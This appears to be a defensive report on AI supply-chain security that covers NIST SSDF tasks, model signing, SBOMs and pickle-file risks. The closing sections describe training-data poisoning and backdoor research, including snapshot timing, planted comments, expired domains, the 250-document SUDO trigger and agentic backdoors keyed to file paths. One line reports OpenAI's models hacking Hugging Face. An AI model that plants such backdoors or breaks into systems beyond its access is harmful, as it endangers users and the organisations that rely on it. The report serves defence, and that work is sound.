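The SSDF has no task for training data. Its nearest equivalent is the advice to validate a program's inputs, which protects the program while it runs but doesn't address data used to build it. The profile adds PW.3.1, under which developers check data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it. Suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering, fact-checking and human inspection. Under PW.3.2, developers also record where the data came from and list any data of unknown origin.

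The example firm would check each customer's records against a checksum made when the customer exported them, search for suspicious clusters of near-identical entries, and have someone read a random sample. Its list of data with unknown origins should be short because it knows who supplied the records, whereas a frontier developer that trains on web pages will have a long list. The profile allows this, which is realistic, but it means a developer can complete the task without knowing who wrote most of its data.

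PW.3.3 calls for including adversarial samples, which are examples designed to make the model fail, in the training and testing data. The profile also recommends controls on their use, which is sensible because a mislabelled folder of them could poison a model.

A contract that refers to these tasks should name the profile as well as the number. The SSDF once used PW.3 for checks on third-party software but later retired the number, so a supplier that looks up "PW.3" in the SSDF will find only a note that the practice has moved.

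Those third-party checks are now in PW.4.4. For an ordinary library, developers look for known flaws, confirm the signature and check that someone still maintains the code. The 2025 draft adds regular checks for changes of ownership. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the integrity, provenance and security of any acquired AI model or dataset, then scanning and thoroughly testing it.

The firm can do most of this with its open-weight model. It can compare the checksum, scan the file for malware and run its own tests. But when developers can't confirm where a compiled program came from, the SSDF's examples suggest building it from verified source code. The firm can't retrain the model in the same way, because it has neither the original training data nor the computing power.

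The profile also suggests considering an existing model before creating a new one. Reuse is good security advice for ordinary software, since a widely examined encryption library is usually safer than one written in-house. The case for reusing models is weaker because their weights are hard to inspect, but the example firm would still use an existing model because of cost.

### Testing before release

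Task PW.8.2 is to plan and run tests on working software and record every problem found. The profile applies this to models and recommends repeating the tests whenever a developer retrains a model or adds a data source. Possible methods include ordinary software tests, penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under PW.7.2, developers should also scan models for malware and backdoors. These scans can find known malware in a file but, like tests, can't rule out a learned backdoor.

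The example firm should run the same tests on the downloaded model and on its fine-tuned version to tell which failures the fine-tuning introduced. It also needs to repeat individual tests, because a model that picks its words partly at random may fail only occasionally, whereas an ordinary program usually gives the same result each time. If a prompt makes the model leak data in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of missing the leak, and the firm needs about 300 to bring that chance below 5%.

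RV.1.1 covers reports of new problems after release. The profile adds a recommendation to log, monitor and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs, which would help the firm notice an attack. But if the customer is a federal agency, those logs contain government data, and GSA's clause limits what the firm and its subcontractors may do with them. The profile doesn't address this conflict because privacy is outside its scope. The firm should agree with the agency on who can read the logs and when to delete them.

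### The firm's evidence

Under PO.3.3, a firm sets up its tools to produce records of secure development. The profile gives one AI example, an attestation that states where a training dataset came from and confirms that nobody has altered it. The example firm could keep the following records for the main tasks.

| Task | Priority in the profile | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.1, separate environments | High | Access rules and login records for each account on the cluster |
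| PS.1.3, protect weights | High | A checksum for every checkpoint, and the names of those who approved each export |
| PS.3.1, archive releases | Low | The released weights, training code, settings and a description of the whole training process |
| PW.3.1, check training data | High | The checks run on each dataset, their results, and what the firm removed |
| PW.3.2, track data origins | Medium | A list of sources, with unknown origins marked |
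| PW.4.4, check acquired components | High | The original model's name, version and checksum, with scan and test results |
| PW.8.2, test the model | High | Test prompts, pass marks set in advance, results, and who accepted any remaining failures |
| RV.2.2, respond to flaws | High | Written rules for withdrawing a model, and the date of the last rollback rehearsal |

The low priority for archiving (PS.3.1) looks like a mistake. A firm can't return to an earlier model it hasn't kept, and Booth and colleagues themselves note, under a different task, that reviewing old training data helps to find the cause of a flaw. A firm with little money for security should move PS.3.1 well up the list.

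### What counts as patching a learned flaw

Suppose a firm's model shows a user another customer's account number whenever a prompt mentions a certain product. In ordinary software, an engineer would correct the faulty line, test the program and release an update. The SSDF then calls for a search for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. A model has no faulty line to correct, because the training records influenced billions of weights at once, and engineers can't simply delete the ones that hold the account number.

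The profile doesn't define a fix for such a flaw, but it does advise developers on managing one until it can be dealt with. Under RV.2.2, they should consider the time and cost of rebuilding a model, and set criteria for when to stop using it or return to an earlier version. They should also consider being ready to withdraw the model at any time and continue without it. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft NIST guide to managing AI-related security risks, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) concede that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and can be difficult to mitigate.

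The firm's quickest option is a filter that blocks account numbers in the model's answers. The numbers would remain in the weights, where a thief could still extract them, and a user might get round the filter by asking the model to spell out the digits. The firm could instead train the model further on examples in which it refuses to give account numbers. This may stop the leak for the prompts that engineers try but leave the numbers in the weights. It may also change the model's behaviour in unrelated ways, so the firm would have to repeat all its tests.

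Rolling back to an earlier version of the model works if that version was not trained on the customer's records. Megas and colleagues recommend keeping tested backups of validated models, clean datasets and configuration files for this purpose. It is hard to tell which backup is clean, since an attacker may have poisoned the data long before anyone noticed.

The closest thing to a patch is to remove the records and fine-tune again from the original download, because that removes the cause. This is feasible for the firm because, by the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning its 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly one 240,000th of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer that finds a flaw in its original training data might have to repeat a run at or above that threshold, so it would have good reason to settle for a filter.

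If the flaw came with the downloaded model, the firm can't remove the cause. It has to switch to a different model or wait for the upstream developer to release a corrected version, and in either case it must repeat its fine-tuning and tests.

A developer should call a learned flaw "fixed" only after removing an identified cause and testing the result, and should describe anything less as a mitigation. Customers need to know the difference because a mitigation can fail when the surrounding software changes. A new task in the 2025 draft of the SSDF, PO.6.3, applies well to mitigations. It has developers periodically review past decisions, particularly decisions to rely on another measure instead of issuing an update.

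### Why large training runs don't reproduce

In a reproducible build, the same source code, tools and settings always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Anyone with the source code can rebuild the program and compare checksums, and a mismatch is a sign that something has changed. SolarWinds compares builds from three separate environments and has to tell harmless differences from tampering, which is easiest when untampered builds match exactly. The 2025 draft lists reproducible builds among its examples for PO.3.2.

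Large training runs usually aren't exactly reproducible, partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a processor adds them can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101 after rounding. A training step adds enormous quantities of numbers across many chips, which often combine them in whatever order they finish. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences grow and two runs end with different weights.

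Engineers can control some other causes of variation. Recording the seed, the starting value for the random choices in a run, lets them repeat the order in which the model reads its data. Changes in hardware and software are harder to control. Chips fail during a run that lasts weeks, the replacements may divide the work differently, and an update to a library can change how it carries out a calculation. Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows the run, but anyone repeating it would still need matching chips and software. For a frontier model, the repeat would also cost about as much as the original.

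Booth and colleagues recommend considering reproducibility when choosing training techniques but don't say how much is enough. Several methods can partly substitute for repeating a training run exactly.

A developer can make everything around the training run exactly reproducible, including data cleaning and code compilation. A second team can then rebuild the dataset and the training software and compare checksums. This would catch a poisoned file added during data preparation, but not one already present in the source.

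Auditors can also replay part of a training run. They load a saved checkpoint, train on the recorded data up to the next checkpoint, and check whether the result is close enough to the saved version. Replaying more of the run takes more compute but makes them more likely to catch tampering. If a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and an intruder tampered with one, replaying ten intervals at random has a 1% chance of including it. The auditors must allow for rounding differences, and a patient attacker could keep each change within that allowance.

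Repeating the whole training run and comparing the two models' test scores provides weaker evidence against tampering. It can show that the recipe works as described, but a backdoored model may score as well as a clean one. The remaining option is to keep records during the run. These require few resources and can cover the whole run, but they are only as trustworthy as the machines and people that produce them.

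The example firm can reproduce its training more easily than a frontier developer can, because its fine-tuning run is short enough to repeat on the same type of chip with a fixed order of operations. If the two results match exactly, the firm has strong evidence that nobody interfered with either run. The match would not be evidence of how the upstream developer trained the original model.

### Official rules on code written by AI

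Booth and colleagues do not distinguish between human-written and AI-written code, because they assume developers should check all code before use. The Pentagon has since gone further with its instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026) quotes the instruction's main terms in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

The instruction encourages using AI to write software but classes the output as "unverified input". AI-generated code goes through the same types of review and security testing as manually written code, and developers remain fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety. Project teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and include that record in the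 software's evidence package, much like an SBOM. Staff may not enter non-public defence code into AI tools that the department hasn't approved or that are outside its systems.

The record of models is the most useful addition. If investigators later find that a coding model had a backdoor or tended to write a particular flaw, the department can use the record to trace the software that the model helped write. The SSDF's ordinary review tasks don't produce that information.

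In a training pipeline, the reach of the rule on human approval depends on what counts as critical. A small error in a script that filters training data can let poisoned examples through, even though the script doesn't look like a security function. The instruction covers the department's own software work, so it would apply to the example firm only through a contract. In that case, the firm should class data filters, reward models and evaluation code as critical and have a person approve every AI-written change to them.

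### The revised SSDF, the control overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST has three relevant projects under way, and none had produced a final text at its last public update.

NIST released the draft of version 1.2 of its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) on 17 December 2025, in response to Executive Order 14306, and took comments until 30 January 2026. In April 2026 the draft was still the newest item on NIST's SSDF page. The draft adds two practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on reliable updates. PS.4 calls for thorough testing, release in stages, and a way to return to the previous version, preferably with customers controlling when updates happen. An agency could use PS.4 to ask a model supplier to keep the old model running until the agency has tested the replacement.

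The draft of version 1.2 doesn't include the AI profile's extra tasks on weights and training data, so developers will still need the profile when the draft becomes final. NIST wrote the profile for version 1.1, and it doesn't cover PO.6 or PS.4.

NIST plans five control overlays for AI, including one for developers. An overlay is a selection of security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST (2025) suggested that linking these controls to the practices in SP 800-218A would help developers build on what they already do. The link could also help buyers, because FedRAMP assessors already test controls from SP 800-53, whereas SP 800-218A has no assessment procedure.

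Progress has been slow. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page offered only an outline of the overlay for predictive AI (models that forecast or classify) and no draft of the developers' overlay.

The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It covers organisations that only use AI as well as those that build it, and it extends to operation and recovery, which SP 800-218A leaves out. For example, it recommends that organisations track a model's settings as strictly as the software itself, and that they limit or block AI agents' ability to run arbitrary code in most applications.

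The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and NIST was still reviewing comments on it after a workshop in January and three online sessions in April and May 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) says participants raised the document's stability over time and the need for consistent AI terms.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. NIST has since renamed the overlays project and now calls the other document the *Cyber SI Profile*, but it did not change documents it had already published. SP 800-218A therefore keeps its title, and a contract should cite it by number and date.

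## Recording and verifying where models and components come from

A developer can keep bad components out of an AI system by listing everything the system contains, checking each item against evidence from its producer, and refusing to load anything that fails. Task PW.4.4 of the SSDF recommends roughly this process. Good tools exist for ordinary software packages, but lists of AI components usually have gaps because few developers publish what they trained their models on. Signatures help with checking, but a validly signed model can still be unsafe.

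### What an SBOM has to contain

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published the first official baseline for SBOMs in July 2021. It had seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its relationship to other components, the list's author and the list's date. It covered only the components a product used directly. A buyer could use the list to find out which version of a library a product contained, but not to check that the copy was genuine.

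In August 2025 CISA released a draft update that added each component's hash, or checksum, and its licence. CISA and agencies from 13 other countries published the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July. Eight of its 17 fields describe each component: producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm, and dependency relationship. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote and signed it, which tool generated it, and whether it was generated before, during or after the build.

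The new baseline also covers components nested at any depth, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires only the top level. Each new software version should come with a new SBOM, though CISA concedes that this could overwhelm both authors and buyers when a cloud service changes many times a day. If a field is empty, the author should say whether the information is unknown or withheld. A buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The baseline is voluntary, and M-26-05 lets agencies choose whether to request SBOMs.

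The baseline applies to AI software but has no AI-specific fields, and two of its rules fit models badly. The first lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, which could include training data. The second defines a dependency as a component "necessary for the operation of the other". A fully fine-tuned model runs without the original download, so the example firm could follow the wording without mentioning the model it started from.

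### What an AI bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models, datasets and training details. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements in May. The list has 50 fields in seven groups, covering the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

The model fields include a hash of the weights, the training methods, and the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The dataset fields record a hash, where the data came from, how the developer collected and processed it, and how sensitive it is. The system fields describe how data moves between components and out to external services. A buyer could use them to learn, for example, that a chat assistant sends some queries to another company's model.

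The G7 list is voluntary, and according to the list, an inventory alone does not protect a supply chain. It has to be used with tools that compare components with published security warnings. This works well for libraries, which have version numbers and public databases of known flaws. For a model, an inventory is more useful after a warning than before one. If investigators find a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, a buyer with good lineage records can search for every product built on it.

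The two dominant machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can hold most of this information. CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023, with space for a model card (a description of the model's purpose, data and test results). SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate profiles for AI and datasets in 2024 and can record which datasets a model was trained on. Tools are less mature than the formats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes OWASP's work on open-source tools for AI inventories as still exploratory.

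### The example firm's inventory

The example firm's inventory would list its serving software and libraries in the usual way. It would also need entries for two models, the one the firm sells and the one it downloaded. The table uses some of the G7's fields and assumes that the upstream developer published the weights and a short model card but no training data.

| Field | Fine-tuned model | Original open-weight model |
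|---|---|---|
| Producer | The firm | The upstream developer |
| Version and date | The firm's release number and date | As given on the download page |
| Hash | The firm's own calculation for each file | The same, compared with the developer's published value |
| Lineage | The original model and its hash | Unknown, unless the developer names a predecessor |
| Training method | Code version and fine-tuning settings | Only what the model card describes |
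| Dataset name and hash | Each customer's export, with its checksum | Unknown |
| Dataset provenance | Customer, export date and cleaning steps | Unknown |
| Dataset sensitivity | Personal data in customer records | Unknown |
| Dataset licence | The customer's contract | Unknown |

The firm can fill in almost every field for its own work but very few for the original model's training data, which accounts for most of the product's abilities. If the model card says "public web data", the firm should quote that as the developer's claim and mark the provenance as "unknown". It might mark its customers' names as "withheld", since one customer has no right to know who the others are. Using separate labels lets buyers distinguish gaps in the firm's knowledge from information it chose not to disclose.

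Most published models would leave similar gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the public descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Only 7.1% named a training dataset in the standard field, and 29.6% named a base model. These figures understate how well serious developers document their models, because most uploads are obscure (fewer than 8% had even one "like") and some developers describe their data elsewhere. But an automated inventory tool reads the standard fields, so it would usually find neither a training dataset nor a base model.

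When lineage records are missing, researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, as well as watermarks that identify a particular model. Such a test could help a defence supplier check whether its base model descends from DeepSeek's weights, which the Pentagon is not allowed to buy. The test can suggest that two models are related, but it can't recover a list of training data.

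Even a completed dataset field only records the developer's claim. A buyer who receives the dataset can check its hash, but a matching hash doesn't prove the developer trained the model on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches lack an efficient way to tie evidence about training data cryptographically to the resulting model. Until one exists, a buyer has to trust the developer or replay part of the training.

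### Model files that can run code

Some model files are dangerous to open, even if they are listed in the inventory. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, saves models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, some of which can call functions by name. An attacker can add a call that downloads and runs malware when the file is loaded. The malware has the same access as the person or job that loaded the file, which on a training cluster may include the datasets and every checkpoint.

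Hugging Face's Safetensors format has no such instructions. The file begins with a header giving the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. PyTorch has also made pickle safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default rejected any function that isn't on an approved list, although users can turn this off.

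A model download can be unsafe even when its weights file is safe. Some models need Python scripts from the same download, and a malicious configuration file can trigger code during loading. The example firm should accept weights only in formats that hold plain numbers and block scripts that come with a model. If it needs a model available only as a pickle, it should convert the file on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data.

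Models flagged as unsafe are reused in other software. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026, a small fraction of the site's models. They found 3,757 of these (22.1%) in at least one public GitHub project. The flagged models had also spread into 185 software packages, 419 fine-tuned models and more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged text classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories.

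The database flags models for risky features as well as for planted malware, and many of the publishers probably meant no harm. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that referred to the flagged models and looked for recurring patterns of use. The more worrying result is that none of those patterns included checking where a model came from or making it safe before loading. A company might run such checks in a deployment system that the researchers couldn't see, so the result is stronger evidence about open-source projects than about large firms.

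Scanners catch crude attacks but miss careful ones. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Each contained a deliberately broken pickle with the malicious instruction near the start. The scanner stopped at the error, but a program loading the file would run the malware before reaching the break. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested 133 ways to reach dangerous functions through pickle, and 89% evaded even the best scanner. The researchers behind the paper were trying to evade detection, so scanners should do better against ordinary attackers. Still, a developer who refuses pickle files altogether doesn't have to rely on a scanner to catch these attacks.

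### Signing a model step by step

A hash published beside a model detects a damaged download, but an intruder who takes over the site can replace both the model and the hash. Model hubs have been breached, as when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A signature protects better because the attacker also needs the developer's signing key or account.

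The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a format for signing models of any size. A developer and a user would apply it as follows.

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release. Changing a single weight changes the hash of its file completely.
2. The developer writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file beside the model.
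4. Before loading the model, the user's machine checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the expected one.
5. The machine recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest. If any file is missing or different, it refuses to load the model.

Signing one list of a model's file hashes is safer than signing each file separately. A 70-billion-parameter model usually comes in dozens of files, and if each were signed separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from two releases into a model that nobody had tested.

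The manifest should cover the whole release, not just the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's message before the model reads it. If the developer signed only the weights, an attacker can edit a template without failing any signature check. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper describes this practice as rare on open model hubs. The user should also check the copy on the serving machine, because a check at download can't detect later changes on the disk.

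Developers can sign with a key they keep themselves or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that links this identity to the signature. A public log then records the signing, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. The developer has no long-term key to steal and can watch the log for signatures it didn't make. A frontier developer might still prefer its own keys for unreleased checkpoints, because public log entries could reveal when it finished a model.

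The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because anyone can make a valid signature under their own name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, shows a verification command in which the user names the expected signer. The example firm must get that name from a source other than the download page, such as a contract or the developer's own website.

Some model hubs have begun to sign the models they distribute. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. A firm that fine-tunes a model should sign its own release whether or not the upstream developer signed the original, because customers need to check the fine-tuned version.

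### SLSA build levels and the Ultralytics compromise

A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the producer made it. OpenSSF's SLSA specification (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses this with build provenance, a record of which source code and process produced a file. The specification defines three levels above zero.

| Build level | What the producer needs | Main protection |
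|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran and what went into it | Against mistakes, such as a release from the wrong source code |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Against changes to the file or record after the build |
| 3 | A platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Against a build that interferes with another or forges its own record |

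SolarWinds's tampered updates could have met level 2, because the build server would have signed a record naming the genuine source code. Level 3 is harder to defeat, but it also depends on the build platform being uncompromised.

An attack on Ultralytics, a popular Python library for computer vision, shows why isolation matters. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a change to the project from a branch whose name contained commands, and one of the project's automated workflows ran them as part of its own script. This let the attacker put altered files in a cache that the workflows shared to save time. The next release build took files from the cache, and the project published two versions that ran a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. As at SolarWinds, the malicious code never appeared in the source repository.

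The first two malicious versions carried valid signed records because the project's real workflow had built them. Investigators used those records to trace the attack, but a user who checked them before installing would have found nothing wrong. The attacker later used an old access token to publish two more versions, which had no signed records. Tools that rejected packages without such records would have blocked both. SLSA level 3 requires the platform to prevent one build from poisoning another's cache.

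SLSA was designed for ordinary software builds, but the example firm can apply its levels to fine-tuning. The firm reaches something like level 1 if the training job automatically records the code version, the settings, and the hashes of the original model, the data and the finished weights. Level 2 would require the cluster's owner to create and sign that record. Level 3 is difficult on a cluster where engineers log in to repair running jobs, since anyone who can change a run can also make its record misleading. The firm could aim for level 3 for its serving software and disclose that its training meets a lower level.

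### What a valid signature leaves open

As with SolarWinds's updates, a valid signature on a backdoored model proves only who issued it. The developer might be malicious, or might have unknowingly trained on poisoned data (the next section explains how). The signature is still useful because it identifies whom a buyer should hold responsible and rules out later tampering by somebody else.

A developer's signature also may not cover the file that people run. Many users run a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. At about four bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to roughly 40. Volunteers often do the conversion, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover the result. The volunteer can sign the smaller file, but a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored file just as easily, as *What You Sign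 Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out.

Somebody else can check a converted model by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai tested whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantised models in the GGUF format, of which 198 qualified. None recorded enough to repeat the conversion exactly, because none described the compiler and processor settings, and the format has no field for them. By contrast, independent testers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, bit for bit.

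The difficulty of reproducing quantised files looks fixable, unlike that of reproducing a large training run. Liu and Tsai tested four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, and could not reproduce any of the main quantised files from the published information. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each block of weights, seven of eight files matched on standard PC processors. A different compiler setting made the output identical across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The trial was small, and they could not reproduce an older release. Repeating the conversion would also reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

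If the example firm quantises its model to save money, it should sign both versions and record the tool, its settings and any data it used to tune the conversion. It should also repeat its safety tests on the smaller version, because customers will use that one.

### Replacing the signature algorithms

Most digital signatures today depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with one could work out a developer's private key from the public key and sign a malicious model in the developer's name. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, June 2026) lists the two most common signature families, RSA and ECDSA, as vulnerable, and Sigstore uses ECDSA by default.

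AI has made the change more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, they named no algorithms but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't tell whether the findings concern signatures, so developers have good reason to plan to replace their existing ones, though no reason to stop trusting them now.

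Official deadlines depend on the customer. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. For civilian agencies, an executive order of June 2026 set a general target of 2030, but Vought's memo sets deadlines for signatures of 2031 on the most important systems and 2035 on the rest. Encryption comes first because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, whereas nobody can use a forged signature until they have the means to make one.

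Contractors may have less time than their customers. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the same order directs the federal purchasing council to propose rules that would require contractors to meet NIST's post-quantum standards by 31 December 2030. The example firm should therefore ask the makers of its signing tools when they will support the new algorithms.

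NIST has standardised two general-purpose replacement signature schemes. One of them, ML-DSA, is fast and fairly compact, but it relies on structured lattices, a type of mathematics on which Anthropic's researchers also found a theoretical attack in November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack needs a quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. It advised organisations to continue the migration, choose the highest security level they can support, and make algorithms easy to replace.

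The alternative, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. Its signatures can take up tens of kilobytes and are slow to make. This hardly matters for a 140-gigabyte model that the developer signs once, though it is a serious drawback for a website that signs thousands of messages a second. A cautious developer could also use a hybrid, signing the manifest with both an old and a new algorithm and telling users to require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms to forge a release.

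The firm will also keep old models in its archive for rollbacks and investigations. Once someone can forge ECDSA signatures, a valid signature will no longer show that an archived model is genuine. The firm should verify each archived model and sign it again with a new algorithm while it can still trust the original signature.

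## Protecting training data from tampering

An attacker can tamper with a developer's training data without breaking into its systems, because much of that data comes from websites that outsiders can edit. In experiments, researchers needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Official advice on data security deals well with changes made after collection, but much less well with data that was already poisoned when the developer collected it. No method reliably finds backdoors in a trained model.

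### How poisoned data reaches a model

Many developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) found that an attacker could still poison a snapshot by editing an article just before it was copied, because the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reversed it. Snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could usually estimate to within half an hour when an article would be copied. From 18 months of editing records, the paper estimated that this method could poison 6.5% of articles, although bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

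Comment sections on ordinary websites give attackers a much wider target. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Text extraction kept 71.9% of their simulated comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%.

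At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. Most have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only about 6,300, which is easy to automate. The researchers used saved pages rather than live sites, where spam filters might raise the number.

Attackers can also tamper with training data by buying expired web domains. Some datasets, such as LAION-400M, list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images, so each developer downloads them separately. LAION-400M pairs about 400 million addresses with captions. When the registration of a listed domain lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images to later downloaders. Carlini and colleagues calculated that control of 0.01% of the images would have cost $60 in 2023. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy and trained a model on it.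 The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. They checked two datasets for signs that anyone had used this method and found none.

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, but outsiders often contribute to them. A developer might buy examples from contractors whose staff include an attacker. The example firm trains on its customers' records. If those include messages to a support desk, anyone who can send one can add text to the training set. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents (models that write and run programs) execute an attacker's code.

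Developers also train on text generated by other models, including rewritten web pages. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A rewritten page also has a different hash from the original, so developers need a separate record of which page it came from.

### The 250-document experiment

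Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more clean data, up to 260 billion tokens.

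Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, the long first stage of training, without fine-tuning.

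The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work reliably at any size with 100. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This result matters more to the example firm because it suggests that a few hundred bad records could affect its model no matter how many good records it uses.

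The study's largest model was much smaller than a frontier model, and producing gibberish is simpler than stealing data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak secrets. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, gradually weakened when they trained the models on more clean data.

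In its summary of the study, Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose their documents before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. Developers gain little from this advantage unless they inspect the data or the model.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through a full training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work by typing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

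One version of the trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request at Anthropic. The most effective poisoned documents resembled changelogs, forum answers and manuals, and stated as fact that such paths called for the malicious command.

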